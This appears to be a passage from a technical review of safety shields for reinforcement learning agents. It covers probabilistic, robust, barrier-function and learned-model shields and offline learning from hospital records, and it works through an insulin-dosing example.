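Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and leave alone any policy that already is. An absolute shield does both when the limit is zero. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can do both if it bases its decisions only on the path so far and the policy's proposed choice.

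Their counterexample can be restated in medical terms. A patient is equally likely to be type A or type B, and the shield observes the type when the patient arrives. Each type has one treatment that always causes harm and one that never does. The limit on the chance of harm is 50%. A policy can meet this limit if it gives the harmful treatment only to type A or only to type B, but a policy that gives it to both types has a 100% chance of harm.

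Suppose a type A patient arrives and the policy proposes the harmful treatment. If the shield blocks the treatment, it interferes with the policy that harms only type A, even though that policy is within the limit. If the shield allows the treatment, it must block the harmful treatment for type B, because otherwise it would allow the policy that harms everyone. But then it interferes with the policy that harms only type B, which is also within the limit. The right decision depends on how the policy would treat a patient of the other type, which the shield cannot observe.

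Heck and colleagues then consider what to assume about the paths a shield does not observe. For an *optimistic shield*, they assume that the policy would act as safely as possible on those paths. The shield adds up the extra risk taken on the observed path, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it, and allows risky actions until the total would exceed the limit. In the dosing example, two strong doses add 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, so the shield allows both and then blocks a third.

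The optimistic shield never changes a policy that stays within the limit, but it can also allow one that exceeds it. Suppose the policy tosses a coin to decide whether the first dose is strong and then gives three strong doses. On each of the two paths, the shield calculates the total risk as if the policy would act safely on the other. The result never exceeds 9.7%, so the shield allows every dose, even though the actual chance of a low is 16.4%.

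A *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous possible behaviour on all other paths. It requires the policy to act safely until the total risk is sure to stay within the limit even under that assumption. In the dosing example, the policy must normally give two standard doses first and may then give two strong ones. This shield makes every policy safe but blocks many that were already safe. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it was hardly more permissive than an absolute shield.

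A *saturated shield* is also safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. In the example with two types of patient, one saturated shield allows the harmful treatment only for type A and another allows it only for type B. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly.

One algorithm starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and expands it step by step, using a log of choices that a policy has made. It adds each choice to the permitted list if even the most dangerous policy that the new list allows would stay within the risk limit. The order matters because a useless choice added early can use up some of the allowed risk that a later choice needs. An online version starts with no log and updates the shield after every episode. It cannot safely update during an episode. For example,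 it might add the harmful treatment for type A while treating a type A patient, and start from the same list and add the harmful treatment for type B while treating a type B patient, so a policy could then harm both.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on simulated tasks. The table gives two results for agents that maximise reward and ignore safety, one from a drone delivery task with a 20% limit and one from a power management task with a 5% limit. The additive threshold shield checks how much each action increases the risk but does not track earlier risks.

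| Shield | Drone: chance of a bad state | Drone: choices allowed | Power: chance of a bad state | Power: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 21% | 0% | 77% |
| Additive threshold | 24% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Built online | 16% | 54% | 4.7% | 84% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% | 5.0% | 85% |
| Built from a log, no memory of the path | 5% | 24% | 4.4% | 84% |

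The additive shield had no effect in either case, but in a few others it stayed within the limit and allowed more choices than the provably safe shields. In the drone task, the shield without memory had to block most choices because it could not distinguish a policy that had already taken risks from one that had not.

Budget shields avoid the impossibility result because they also receive the policy's division of its budget. Before the patient's type is known, the policy must divide an average budget of 0.5 between the two types. It can assign 1 to type A and 0 to type B, the reverse, or 0.5 to each. When a type A patient arrives, the shield only needs to compare the proposed treatment with the budget already assigned to type A. A policy that plans to harm both types would need a budget of 1 for each, which exceeds the average of 0.5, so the shield rejects the plan before any patient arrives.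 Every policy that meets the limit has a division that allows its treatments.

The disadvantage is that the policy has to supply these budgets. A hospital could not put a budget shield around a trained policy that outputs only doses, unless somebody retrained it or worked out the budgets separately. Heck and colleagues' shields need only the policy's choices, including the probabilities if it chooses at random.

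### Shielding a simulated drone

Könighofer and colleagues tested two pre-shields, an absolute shield and a simple threshold shield, on their simulated delivery drone. They trained the policies using PPO, with and without the shields, and penalized collisions in both cases.

In one test, the drone had to avoid buildings and a second drone. The model treated the second drone as an opponent trying to cause a collision, so the shield's guarantee did not depend on how that drone actually behaved. Over five runs, the shielded policy never collided, and it reached a similar reward to the unshielded policy in much less time. The shield handled the hardest part of the task, which was avoiding the second drone.

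The other test had a single drone, which wind had a 5% chance of blowing off course in each cell of the grid. The shields assessed risk over the next 20 steps, with thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5%. The 3% and 5% shields still let the drone fly between the buildings, as it did without a shield, but kept it slightly further from the walls. The zero-risk shield made it fly around the buildings, which lowered its reward.

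Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training. The 3% and 5% shields also produced faster learning and higher rewards than either the zero-risk shield or no shield. They probably helped by ruling out dangerous routes early while keeping the useful ones. But these thresholds apply to each decision, so the chance of a crash over a whole flight can be higher than 3% or 5%.

### Tools and scale

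Pranger and Könighofer blame the limited use of shields partly on software. Tempest, the only tool they know of that builds shields for probabilistic environments, ran mainly from the command line, while most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python. Their new library, TempestPy, connects Tempest to Python.

The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. Before training, TempestPy calculates and stores the risk of every action in every state. During use, a function the user writes translates each observation into a state of the model, and the shield looks up the risks for that state. A mistake in this function would make the shield check the wrong state, even if the model were perfect.

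One test of TempestPy used a grid with slippery tiles beside lava and shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. With either shield, the learner earned high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. An unshielded learner also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another grid, a shield with a threshold of zero helped the learner avoid a patrolling opponent, while an unshielded learner never learned to do so effectively.

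The paper describes these shields as provably enforcing the threshold. They do enforce it for each action's calculated risk, but TempestPy checks actions separately, so the total risk can still exceed the threshold, as it does with four strong doses.

Writing the model is still the hardest part of building a shield. TempestPy includes grid worlds that generate their own models, which they can do because they are programs, but a model of a patient has to come from physiology and data.

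The number of states limits all of these methods. Könighofer and colleagues report that the most advanced ones can handle billions, but TempestPy has to list every state, which restricts it to small models. Designers therefore leave anything that does not affect safety out of the model. For a version of Pac-Man, the model behind Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield left out the coins and included only the positions and directions of the player and the ghost, but it still had over 100,000 states.

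The same simplification would be essential in medicine. A model that sorted each of 48 past glucose readings into ten bands would have 10⁴⁸ states. A model with 20 levels each for current glucose, its rate of change and the insulin still active would have 8,000. The smaller model supports a guarantee only if those three values contain all the information relevant to the risk.

A shield takes little time to use once it is built. In Heck and colleagues' tests on a single processor core, using models with up to 87,000 states, even the slowest shield checked about 700 choices per second, whereas a pump that doses every five minutes needs only one check per dose.

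### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Looking several steps ahead normally requires a model of how the environment changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by assessing *options*, which are fixed sequences of behaviour such as "drive to the next intersection". A designer writes rules that give the probability that each step is safe. A separate estimator learns from experience the probability that all the steps in an option will be safe. The shield multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each option by this estimate and rescales the results to add up to 1.

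They tested the method on two simulated city maps, with ten runs for each setting. On one map, the vehicle had a 30% chance of repeating its previous move at each step, so it had to plan ahead near pedestrians. Compared with a shield that assessed one step at a time, the option shield reduced violations by 75%, or by 98% if the estimator had been trained beforehand. Both learned to reach the goal almost optimally. Training the estimator beforehand requires data, which in a clinic someone would have to gather without harming patients.

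This kind of shield makes unsafe choices less likely but does not limit the total risk. Suppose a dosing policy is equally likely to choose four strong doses, which are safe 81.5% of the time, or four standard doses, which are always safe. The shield lowers the probability of choosing the strong doses from 50% to 45%, which reduces the chance of an unsafe outcome only from 9.3% to 8.3%. If the policy always chooses the strong doses, rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 brings that choice back to 100%, and the risk stays at 18.5%.

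### Several limits and nested rules

A budget shield for two limits, such as one on lows and one on dangerous highs, must account for which combinations of the two risks are achievable. Two separate budgets don't capture this, because the treatment that minimizes one risk may not minimize the other. In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the single number β with a set of achievable combinations for every state.

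For the rules in *SC2* that contain one probability inside another, the enlarged state contains a probability for each of the outer and inner statements and a record of which parts of the rule must hold. For each possible outcome, the policy chooses the next set of values, and the shield checks that they are consistent with the model and that some treatment could achieve them together. The shield evaluates how likely the policy is to choose each action, since an action may be acceptable only if it is rare, like the third strong dose. The resulting algorithm is provably safe during training and in use, and it finds the best policy among those that follow the rule. Each additional statement adds values to the state, which makes the learning problem larger.

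A shield can also support a goal such as "glucose eventually returns to range" by blocking actions that would make the goal impossible. But it can guarantee that the policy reaches the goal only under a further assumption, such as that the policy keeps trying all the permitted actions.

All these guarantees assume that the shield has the exact current state, but a dosing shield would have only partial information. Könighofer and colleagues warn that computing policies with partial information is hard and sometimes impossible. A designer can still build a cautious shield, for instance one that allows only actions that are safe in every state that fits the observations. If the observations give little information, the shield may allow very few actions.

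## Building a shield when the model must be learned

A shield's guarantee applies to its model, so it protects a patient only if the model is right. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the drone's vision system recognises an obstacle. In medicine, even the probabilities are uncertain, because they are estimates from a limited number of patients.

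The obvious estimate of a risk is its observed frequency. Suppose a strong dose causes a low 5% of the time and the designer has records of 40 strong doses. There is a 40% chance that these records include at most one low. The estimated risk per dose is then 2.5% or less, so the shield allows four strong doses because their estimated total risk is below 10%, although the patient's actual total risk is 18.5%.

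### Planning for the worst plausible values

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimate with an interval:

1. Try every action in every state many times, using a simulator, and count how often each next state follows.
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each transition probability.
3. Build a shield that assumes the most harmful probabilities the intervals allow.

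The result of the second step is a *robust MDP*, which has a set of possible probabilities where an ordinary MDP has single values. The shield tracks a violation budget, as in the previous section, but the average of the next budgets must now stay within the current budget q even in the worst case:

max Σ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q

The maximum is over all probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that lie within their intervals and add up to 1.

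If the intervals contain all the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit in the real environment, during and after training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, when the risk calculations are exact, the shield permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals.

The confidence level is separate from the limit on harm. At 95% confidence, up to one data set in twenty may produce intervals that miss a true value. Treating more patients does not average out this error, because all of them would rely on the same faulty shield.

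Suppose 10 of 200 observed strong doses caused a low. The 95% interval for the risk runs from about 2.4% to 9.0%. One strong dose fits the 10% limit even at the upper end, but two could carry a risk of 17%. Two are certain to fit only if the upper end is at most 5.13%. If the true risk is 5%, getting the upper end that low takes roughly 100,000 observed doses, provided the observed frequency is no higher than 5%. About 290,000 doses would give a 90% chance of getting it that low.

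A budget shield can work with less data because it can allow a dose some of the time. The table assumes that exactly 5% of the observed doses caused a low and that the policy takes strong doses as early as it can.

| Strong doses observed | 95% interval for the risk | Permitted chance of a strong first dose | Permitted chance of a second, after no low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 89% | 0% |
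| 200 | 2.4% to 9.0% | 100% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 100% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 100% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% to 5.1% | 100% | 99.8% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes well before 100,000 doses. After 200 doses, the patient's actual risk under these rules is about 5.6%, so nearly half of the permitted risk goes unused because the rules are cautious about the estimate.

### How much data the intervals need

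These figures are for a single unknown probability. A larger model has many, and all the intervals must be right at once, so the method divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the transitions. A patient model with 8,000 states, three possible doses and five possible next states for each state and dose would have 120,000 transitions. Each interval could then have only about a 4 in 10 million chance of being wrong, and keeping it as narrow as before would take nearly seven times as many samples. Estimating the probabilities for every state and dose as precisely as 200 strong doses estimated the single one would take over 30 million doses in total.

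A simulator can start from any of 8,000 states and repeat any action, but a hospital cannot do this with patients, and its records will contain few large doses given to people whose glucose was already low. The designer could pool data from similar states, but the guarantee would then depend on those states having the same risk.

Counting also cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. If none of 1,000 standard doses caused a low, the upper end of the interval is still 0.37%, and four standard doses could together carry a risk of 1.5%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer two solutions. The designer can list the possible transitions in advance, or assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, about 370 identical results rule out any other outcome at the usual confidence level. A severe allergic reaction that affects one patient in 100,000 would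 violate this assumption, and the shield could treat the reaction as impossible.

The intervals account only for sampling error. If the records come from adults and the hospital uses the shield for children, more adult records do not help. More records also do not protect an unusually sensitive patient, because they narrow the intervals around the average risk.

The method is too pessimistic in another respect. It assumes the worst value separately for every state and action, but a patient's insulin sensitivity affects the response to every dose, so the combination of worst values may not match any possible patient. Accounting for such links makes the best robust policy NP-hard to compute in general.

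### Robust shields in simulation

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state-action pair and set the overall confidence at 95%. For comparison, they built some shields from observed frequencies and others from the true probabilities.

The shields based on observed frequencies often earned high reward, but they frequently broke the limit with small or moderate samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit in the tests. They lost reward when data was scarce, but their results approached those of a shield with the true model as samples increased. In the version of Pac-Man where moves sometimes slip, small samples gave such wide intervals that no shield could meet the requirement.

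The tests are weaker evidence about rare harm. Four of the six tasks allowed a 50% chance of breaking the rule, while the other two allowed 5% and 1%. Each evaluation ran for 15 episodes, with results averaged over three runs. Where the limit was 1%, a policy that broke the rule in 5% of episodes would still have a 10% chance of completing all 45 without a violation, so confidence in the strict limits has to come from the proof and its assumptions.

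### Barrier functions

Blood glucose varies continuously, so a model with a finite number of states has to sort it into bands. Control engineers have developed filters that handle continuous states directly. One of these uses a *control barrier function* h(x), which is zero or positive in safe states x and negative elsewhere. The usual model is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f describes how the state changes by itself and g describes the effect of action u. Every action must satisfy

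∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h, so h may fall quickly when the state is far from the boundary of the safe set, must fall more slowly as the state approaches the boundary, and may not fall at all once the state reaches it. If the state starts in the safe set and every action satisfies the inequality, the state never leaves.

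The filter chooses the action u closest to the policy's action among those that satisfy the inequality, by minimising ‖u − u_policy‖². This is known as *projection*. Because the inequality is linear in u, the projection is a small quadratic programme that a computer can normally solve at every step.

In a simplified insulin model, each unit lowers glucose by 20 mg/dL at once and nothing else affects it. If h is glucose minus 70, and α(h) is h per hour, the condition becomes

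insulin rate ≤ (glucose − 70) / 20

At a glucose level of 110 mg/dL, the filter allows up to 2 units of insulin an hour. It reduces a proposal of 3 units to 2 and leaves a proposal of 1 unchanged. At 70 mg/dL, it allows no insulin.

Suppose the patient exercises, which lowers glucose by another 10 mg/dL an hour. At 75 mg/dL, the inequality then requires a negative dose of insulin. A barrier function is valid only if every state in the safe set has an available action that satisfies the inequality. A pump that can only lower glucose must therefore keep a larger margin, or the system needs a way to raise glucose, such as the hormone glucagon.

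*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses barriers that change with time to enforce deadlines while the policy learns. For example, a drone might have to reach a moving charging station every few minutes. The barrier compares the time remaining with the worst-case journey time, in which the station moves away at full speed and disturbances slow the drone as much as possible. The learner needs no model of its surroundings, but the barrier does, and the paper assumes that the drone's velocity is its command plus a disturbance of known maximum size. More complicated movement would need a different calculation of what the drone can reach. Yüksel and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulation.

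### Checking that a backup policy can recover

Finding a valid barrier for complicated dynamics can be very hard. The computation needed for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for finding safe sets, grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six.

*Model predictive shielding* checks each action by simulation, which avoids computing the whole safe set in advance. It needs a backup policy and a set of states within which that policy can keep the system safe forever. Before each action, the shield simulates the action followed by several steps of the backup policy. If every simulated state is safe and the last is inside the set, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. It can still recover because the previous check simulated it from the present state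 and found that it reached the set safely.

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026), the original method and its extensions mostly assume a known environment without randomness. Another version samples random futures from a known model, but this takes a lot of computation when the permitted risk is small. To show with 95% confidence that a recovery fails less than once in 100,000 times, the shield would need to simulate about 300,000 recoveries without a failure before each action.

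A *predictive safety filter* searches for a safe sequence of actions instead of relying on one fixed backup policy. It keeps the first action as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. The filter usually permits more actions than model predictive shielding, but it must solve an optimisation problem at every step. If it cannot find a new plan in time, it follows the rest of its last one. The guarantee is exact only if the model is exact, so an uncertain model requires safety margins, which widen as the plan gets longer.

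These methods can keep a system safe but still choose poor replacement actions. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, note that shields commonly pick a random safe action or use a fixed controller, without considering future reward. Their shield simulates safe sequences of actions and uses the results to update its estimates of each action's value. In grid worlds, looking ahead a few steps could be enough to find the best path. The method still needs a model that it can use to make safe predictions.

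### Learning the dynamics behind a backup policy

Goodall's shield learns the system's dynamics during training. For each proposed action, it uses Gaussian processes to predict the next state and then the states that the backup policy would reach. Each prediction is an ellipsoid, a region that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one also lies inside the set where the backup policy can keep the system.

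The tolerances at each step add up to an upper limit on the chance of harm during the episode. With a tolerance of 0.01% per step over 1,000 steps, that chance is at most 10%.

The agent trains in the learned model without a shield and uses one only in the real environment, so the final policy may still need the shield.

The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that the Gaussian processes' uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the true distribution of future states is close to normal. The designer must also supply the backup policy and its safe set before learning starts. That requires some knowledge of the dynamics, at least near a stable state, even though the method is for systems with unknown dynamics. For a hopping robot, Goodall obtained the backup policy by approximating the simulator's dynamics near an upright position.

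The table shows the average reward for four of the ten tasks and, in brackets, the measured probability of staying safe after training. The predictive shield was given the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances, which made its tasks easier. CPO and the multiplier method had no backup policy.

| Task | Gaussian process shield | Predictive shield | CPO | PPO with a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
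| Balance a pole at a target speed | 31 (100%) | 65 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Drive up a hill | 91 (100%) | 81 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Avoid an awkward obstacle | 23 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The shield was perfectly safe at the end of training in all ten tasks, but in the driving task, violations occurred early in training, before the learned model was accurate enough. This early period would be the most worrying with real patients, and the proof does not cover it. Another limitation appeared in the hopping robot task, where the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted and the robot earned its 1,000 points by staying upright. Goodall attributes such results to the quality of the backup policy and the size of its safe set.

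Exact Gaussian process calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, so Goodall uses approximations. Each shield check also takes longer the further ahead it predicts, and checking every step took up most of the training time.

### Shielding with a learned estimate of cost

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, build a shield without a model. Their method, ProSh, trains a neural network called a *cost critic* to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. A budget tracks how much expected cost is still allowed. If the policy's proposal would exceed this budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

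Suppose the budget has 0.02 expected lows left at the last dosing decision. A strong dose would use 0.05, so the shield gives it with 40% probability and otherwise gives the standard dose.

Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and let γ be the discount factor for cost. The expected cost can exceed the initial budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.001 lows allows an excess of 0.20, twice the dosing example's limit. A designer can leave room for this by starting with a smaller budget, but has no practical way to measure the critic's largest error in states the learner has hardly visited. The guarantee is therefore weakest early in training, when the critic has little experience.

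Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. It stayed below the cost limit throughout in two speed-control tasks and after a few steps in two circling tasks. In the two tasks with randomly placed hazards, average cost was near or below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. A version of Sauté was always safe in those two tasks but earned very little reward. ProSh needs extra networks and training, but once it is in use, checking an action takes little more computation than running those networks. The proof that its shield still permits the best policy covers only environments without randomness, so it does not apply to patients.

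### Calibrating predictions with past errors

*Conformal prediction* can add a guarantee to almost any predictor, including a neural network. The designer sets aside n past cases, called *calibration data*, and measures the predictor's error on each. For an allowed failure rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest error, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. A new error will exceed this threshold with probability at most α, provided that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information.

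Suppose a program forecasts the lowest glucose after a dose, and the designer has 99 forecasts with known outcomes. For a failure rate of 5%, the designer takes the 95th smallest overestimate. If that overestimate is 25 mg/dL, a shield that keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL should allow a dose only when the forecast is at least 95 mg/dL.

This limits dangerous mistakes to 5% of all proposed doses, including those the shield blocks. If the shield allows only one dose in ten, up to half of the allowed doses could be unsafe. With 288 decisions a day, a 5% rate also means about 14 mistakes a day. To limit the chance of any mistake in a day to 10%, a designer could divide that 10% equally among the decisions, but this would take nearly 2,900 calibration cases. A designer could instead record the largest error in each day and treat the day as one case. Nine days would then be enough, but the threshold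 would be the largest error in the sample, and the shield might block most doses.

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in reinforcement learning. Calibration data gathered under a cautious policy may not represent a new policy that gives more insulin, and every policy change during training can change the errors again. Randomly splitting past cases between training and calibration does not fix this.

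*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set the threshold at which a shield intervenes on a robot that must not spill a bottle. A learned model predicts the probability of failure during each proposed short series of movements, and a fallback controller takes over if the highest predicted probability reaches the threshold. Calibrating the threshold takes little compute, but the shield has to run the model for every proposed series.

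### When the shield cannot see the whole state

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception system outputs a set of states likely to include the true one, and the shield chooses the permitted actions for that set. This accounts for some camera errors, but the designer still needs a model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. The number of possible sets also grows exponentially with the number of states. Twenty states give about a million sets, so the paper suggests calculating the permitted actions only for sets that occur in use.

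The cautious shield from the previous section must track which states are still possible, using past observations as well as the current one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) represents these states as a set called the *belief support*. After each action, the shield finds every state that could follow from a state in the set and keeps those consistent with the new observation.

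For example, an insulin pump may have no record of whether the patient has also injected insulin with a pen. The shield must then block any dose that would be unsafe after an injection. If the model rules out stable glucose an hour after an injection, and glucose has stayed stable, the shield can drop the possibility of an injection and allow more insulin.

This method requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. Extra transitions in the model make the shield more cautious, while missing ones can make it unsafe. Because the method ignores probabilities, a one-in-a-million state restricts the shield as much as a likely one. If sensor noise could produce any reading in any state, observations would never rule out any state. Probabilities would let the shield give less weight to unlikely states, but using them would require estimating them, which belief supports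 avoid.

Large models have too many possible belief supports to list. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps the calculation manageable by building a shield from smaller sub-shields that limit the number of states in a belief support.

### Delayed effects

Insulin continues to lower glucose for hours, so a patient with a safe reading may already have received too much. The barrier in the earlier example relied on insulin working at once. If insulin works gradually, the current change in glucose depends on earlier doses, so the new dose does not appear in the inequality and the barrier does not restrict it.

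The designer can correct this by including active insulin in the state. If each active unit will eventually lower glucose by 20 mg/dL, a better barrier is

h = glucose − 20 × active insulin − 70

A patient at 110 mg/dL with 1.5 units still active has h = 10, so the filter allows 0.5 units an hour. With the original barrier, h would be 40 and the filter would allow 2 units an hour.

A shield that forecasts the effects of an action must forecast far enough ahead to include delayed effects. If insulin acts for five hours, a forecast of 20 five-minute steps, or 100 minutes, can miss most of its effect. Covering the full five hours takes 60 steps, and a learned model's predictions become less certain with each one. The shield may then block a safe dose because the forecast is too uncertain.

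### When no safe action is left

A shield can run out of permitted actions if the patient starts outside the winning region, a sensor fails, or an event outside the model occurs. If this happens while the designer is building a robust shield, they can gather more data to narrow the intervals before relaxing the safety rule.

During use, the system needs a fallback, such as braking or the least risky action. The robust shield's software uses a stored mix of actions that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. This fallback handles unsuitable proposals while the patient's state fits the model, but it cannot help once the intervals are wrong. ProSh gives the whole remaining budget to the action its critic rates safest. A barrier filter can allow the smallest possible violation of its inequality, which keeps it running but removes the guarantee.

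In medicine, a shield may have no fallback equivalent to braking a car. Stopping insulin does not remove what the patient has already received, and stopping it for too long can cause dangerously high glucose. A useful fallback may need other actions, such as giving carbohydrate or glucagon, or calling a clinician early enough for them to respond.

An absolute shield that starts inside its winning region should never need a fallback, because a safe action is always available under its model. If the shield finds no safe action, either the model or the reported state is wrong. Choosing the action with the lowest calculated risk would rely on the same faulty information, so a simple treatment that clinicians have tested separately may be the better fallback.

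## Learning and testing treatment policies from hospital records

A robust shield needs many samples of every action in every state. A simulator can supply them, but intensive care has no simulator that is good enough. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail, has neither a high-performance simulator nor an expert consensus on treatment. Training a policy by trial and error on critically ill patients would be unethical. But hospitals keep detailed records of the treatments doctors gave and what happened next, and offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on those records without new trials.

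Researchers usually divide each patient's stay into steps of one to four hours. The state contains vital signs and laboratory results, the action is the treatment during that step, and the reward might be survival. A policy learned from these records can in principle do better than any one doctor, because it can combine good decisions made for different patients.

### What the records leave out

Doctors give some doses rarely and others never. Many offline methods learn Q(s, a), the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, by repeating the update

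Q(s, a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Taking the maximum selects the highest estimate, which may be high only by luck. Suppose a very strong dose causes a low 20% of the time, and the records contain three such doses in some state. There is a 51% chance that none of the three caused a low, which would make the dose look harmless. A policy that learned by trial would give the dose again and soon correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't test it, and among hundreds of states it will find several harmful doses that look safe by chance. If no doctor ever gave the dose, the network's estimate is a guess based on other doses and other patients.

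Doctors also act on things that nobody records. *Confounding* occurs when such a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. In the invented example below, half the patients with identical records look very ill at the bedside and half do not. The drug helps both groups.

| Appearance | Given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 80% | 30% | 40% |
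| Less ill | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The records omit patients' appearance, so they show that 25% of treated patients died, compared with 16% of untreated patients. A policy trained on them would withhold a drug that saves lives, and data from more patients would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Confounding can also make a harmful treatment look good if doctors mostly give it to patients who are already recovering. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes a related problem in which electronic records miss some of the fluid a patient loses, so a program may recommend more fluid when the clinician can see that the patient already has too much.

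### Keeping the policy close to the evidence

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) deals with rare doses by making the value estimates pessimistic. For each recorded step, it adds a term to the usual prediction error:

α [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_doctor) ]

The first part is close to the highest Q value in the state. Training therefore lowers the highest estimates and raises the estimate for the dose the doctor gave. α sets the strength of this effect. A dose can keep a high estimate only if the records support it, so the policy may also exclude good treatments that few doctors tried.

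Simpler rules forbid any dose that doctors seldom gave in a similar state, or penalise the policy for moving away from their choices. Neither helps with confounding, which makes the estimated value of the drug in the example above wrong even though the drug is common in the records.

The designer can also keep cost separate from reward and set a limit on the cost, as in constrained training. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* does this. But the cost estimate comes from the same records as everything else. If a dose was used 20 times in the records with no lows, the 95% upper bound on its risk is still 14%. An offline learner can't give the dose more often to lower that bound, as an online learner could.

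A clinical limit on the dose holds however badly a policy has been learned, because it does not depend on any estimate. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends hourly insulin doses, and capped its doses at 10 units an hour. Only 2.29% of the recorded doses were higher, and a doctor would decide on any dose that large. Doses far below the cap can still be too much for a patient whose glucose is already falling.

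### Testing a policy on other people's decisions

A finished policy needs a test, but the test patients received the doctors' treatment. Off-policy evaluation estimates how they would have done under the new policy. Its classical method, *importance sampling*, gives each patient's record a weight:

w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

Each patient's weight, w, is a product over all the patient's treatment decisions. Each factor is the probability that the new policy would give the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that the doctors would give it. The estimated value of the new policy is the average, over patients, of w times the patient's total reward. The weight is large when the new policy would have been much more likely than the doctors to give the patient's treatments, and zero if it would never have given one of them.

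Suppose the new policy always gives one particular dose in each state, and doctors choose that dose half the time. With ten decisions, about 1 record in 1,024 follows the new policy throughout. That record gets a weight of 1,024, and the others get a weight of zero. Desman and colleagues had 5,228 training patients, so about five would have a nonzero weight. A fair test should use patients kept out of training. The study had 920 of those, so on average fewer than one would have a nonzero weight.

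Five records provide almost no information about a rare harm. If the new policy harms 1% of patients, there is a 95% chance that none of the five came to harm. If none did, the 95% upper bound on the risk is still 45%. To lower that bound to 1%, the analyst would need 299 matching records with no harm, which would take a database of about 306,000 patients. A claim that an offline policy avoids a rare harm therefore needs support other than this kind of test, such as a hard limit on the dose.

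*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias, and the estimate is still an average over the few patients whose treatment happened to match the policy's. An analyst also has to use the records to estimate how likely the doctors were to choose each treatment. If the doctors relied on something unrecorded, the weights are wrong.

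*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) uses no importance weights. It trains a network to predict the new policy's total reward by repeatedly moving Q(s, a) towards r + γ Q(s′, π_new(s′)). Every recorded step contributes, even if the doctor's next dose differed from the new policy's. But the network has to predict the effect of doses that doctors did not give, so the evaluation can share the errors made when training the policy.

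### Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis

The best-known offline policy in medicine comes from a 2018 paper by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their system recommends intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. They sorted patients into 750 states using 48 variables and divided each treatment into five dose levels, giving 25 possible actions every four hours. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died.

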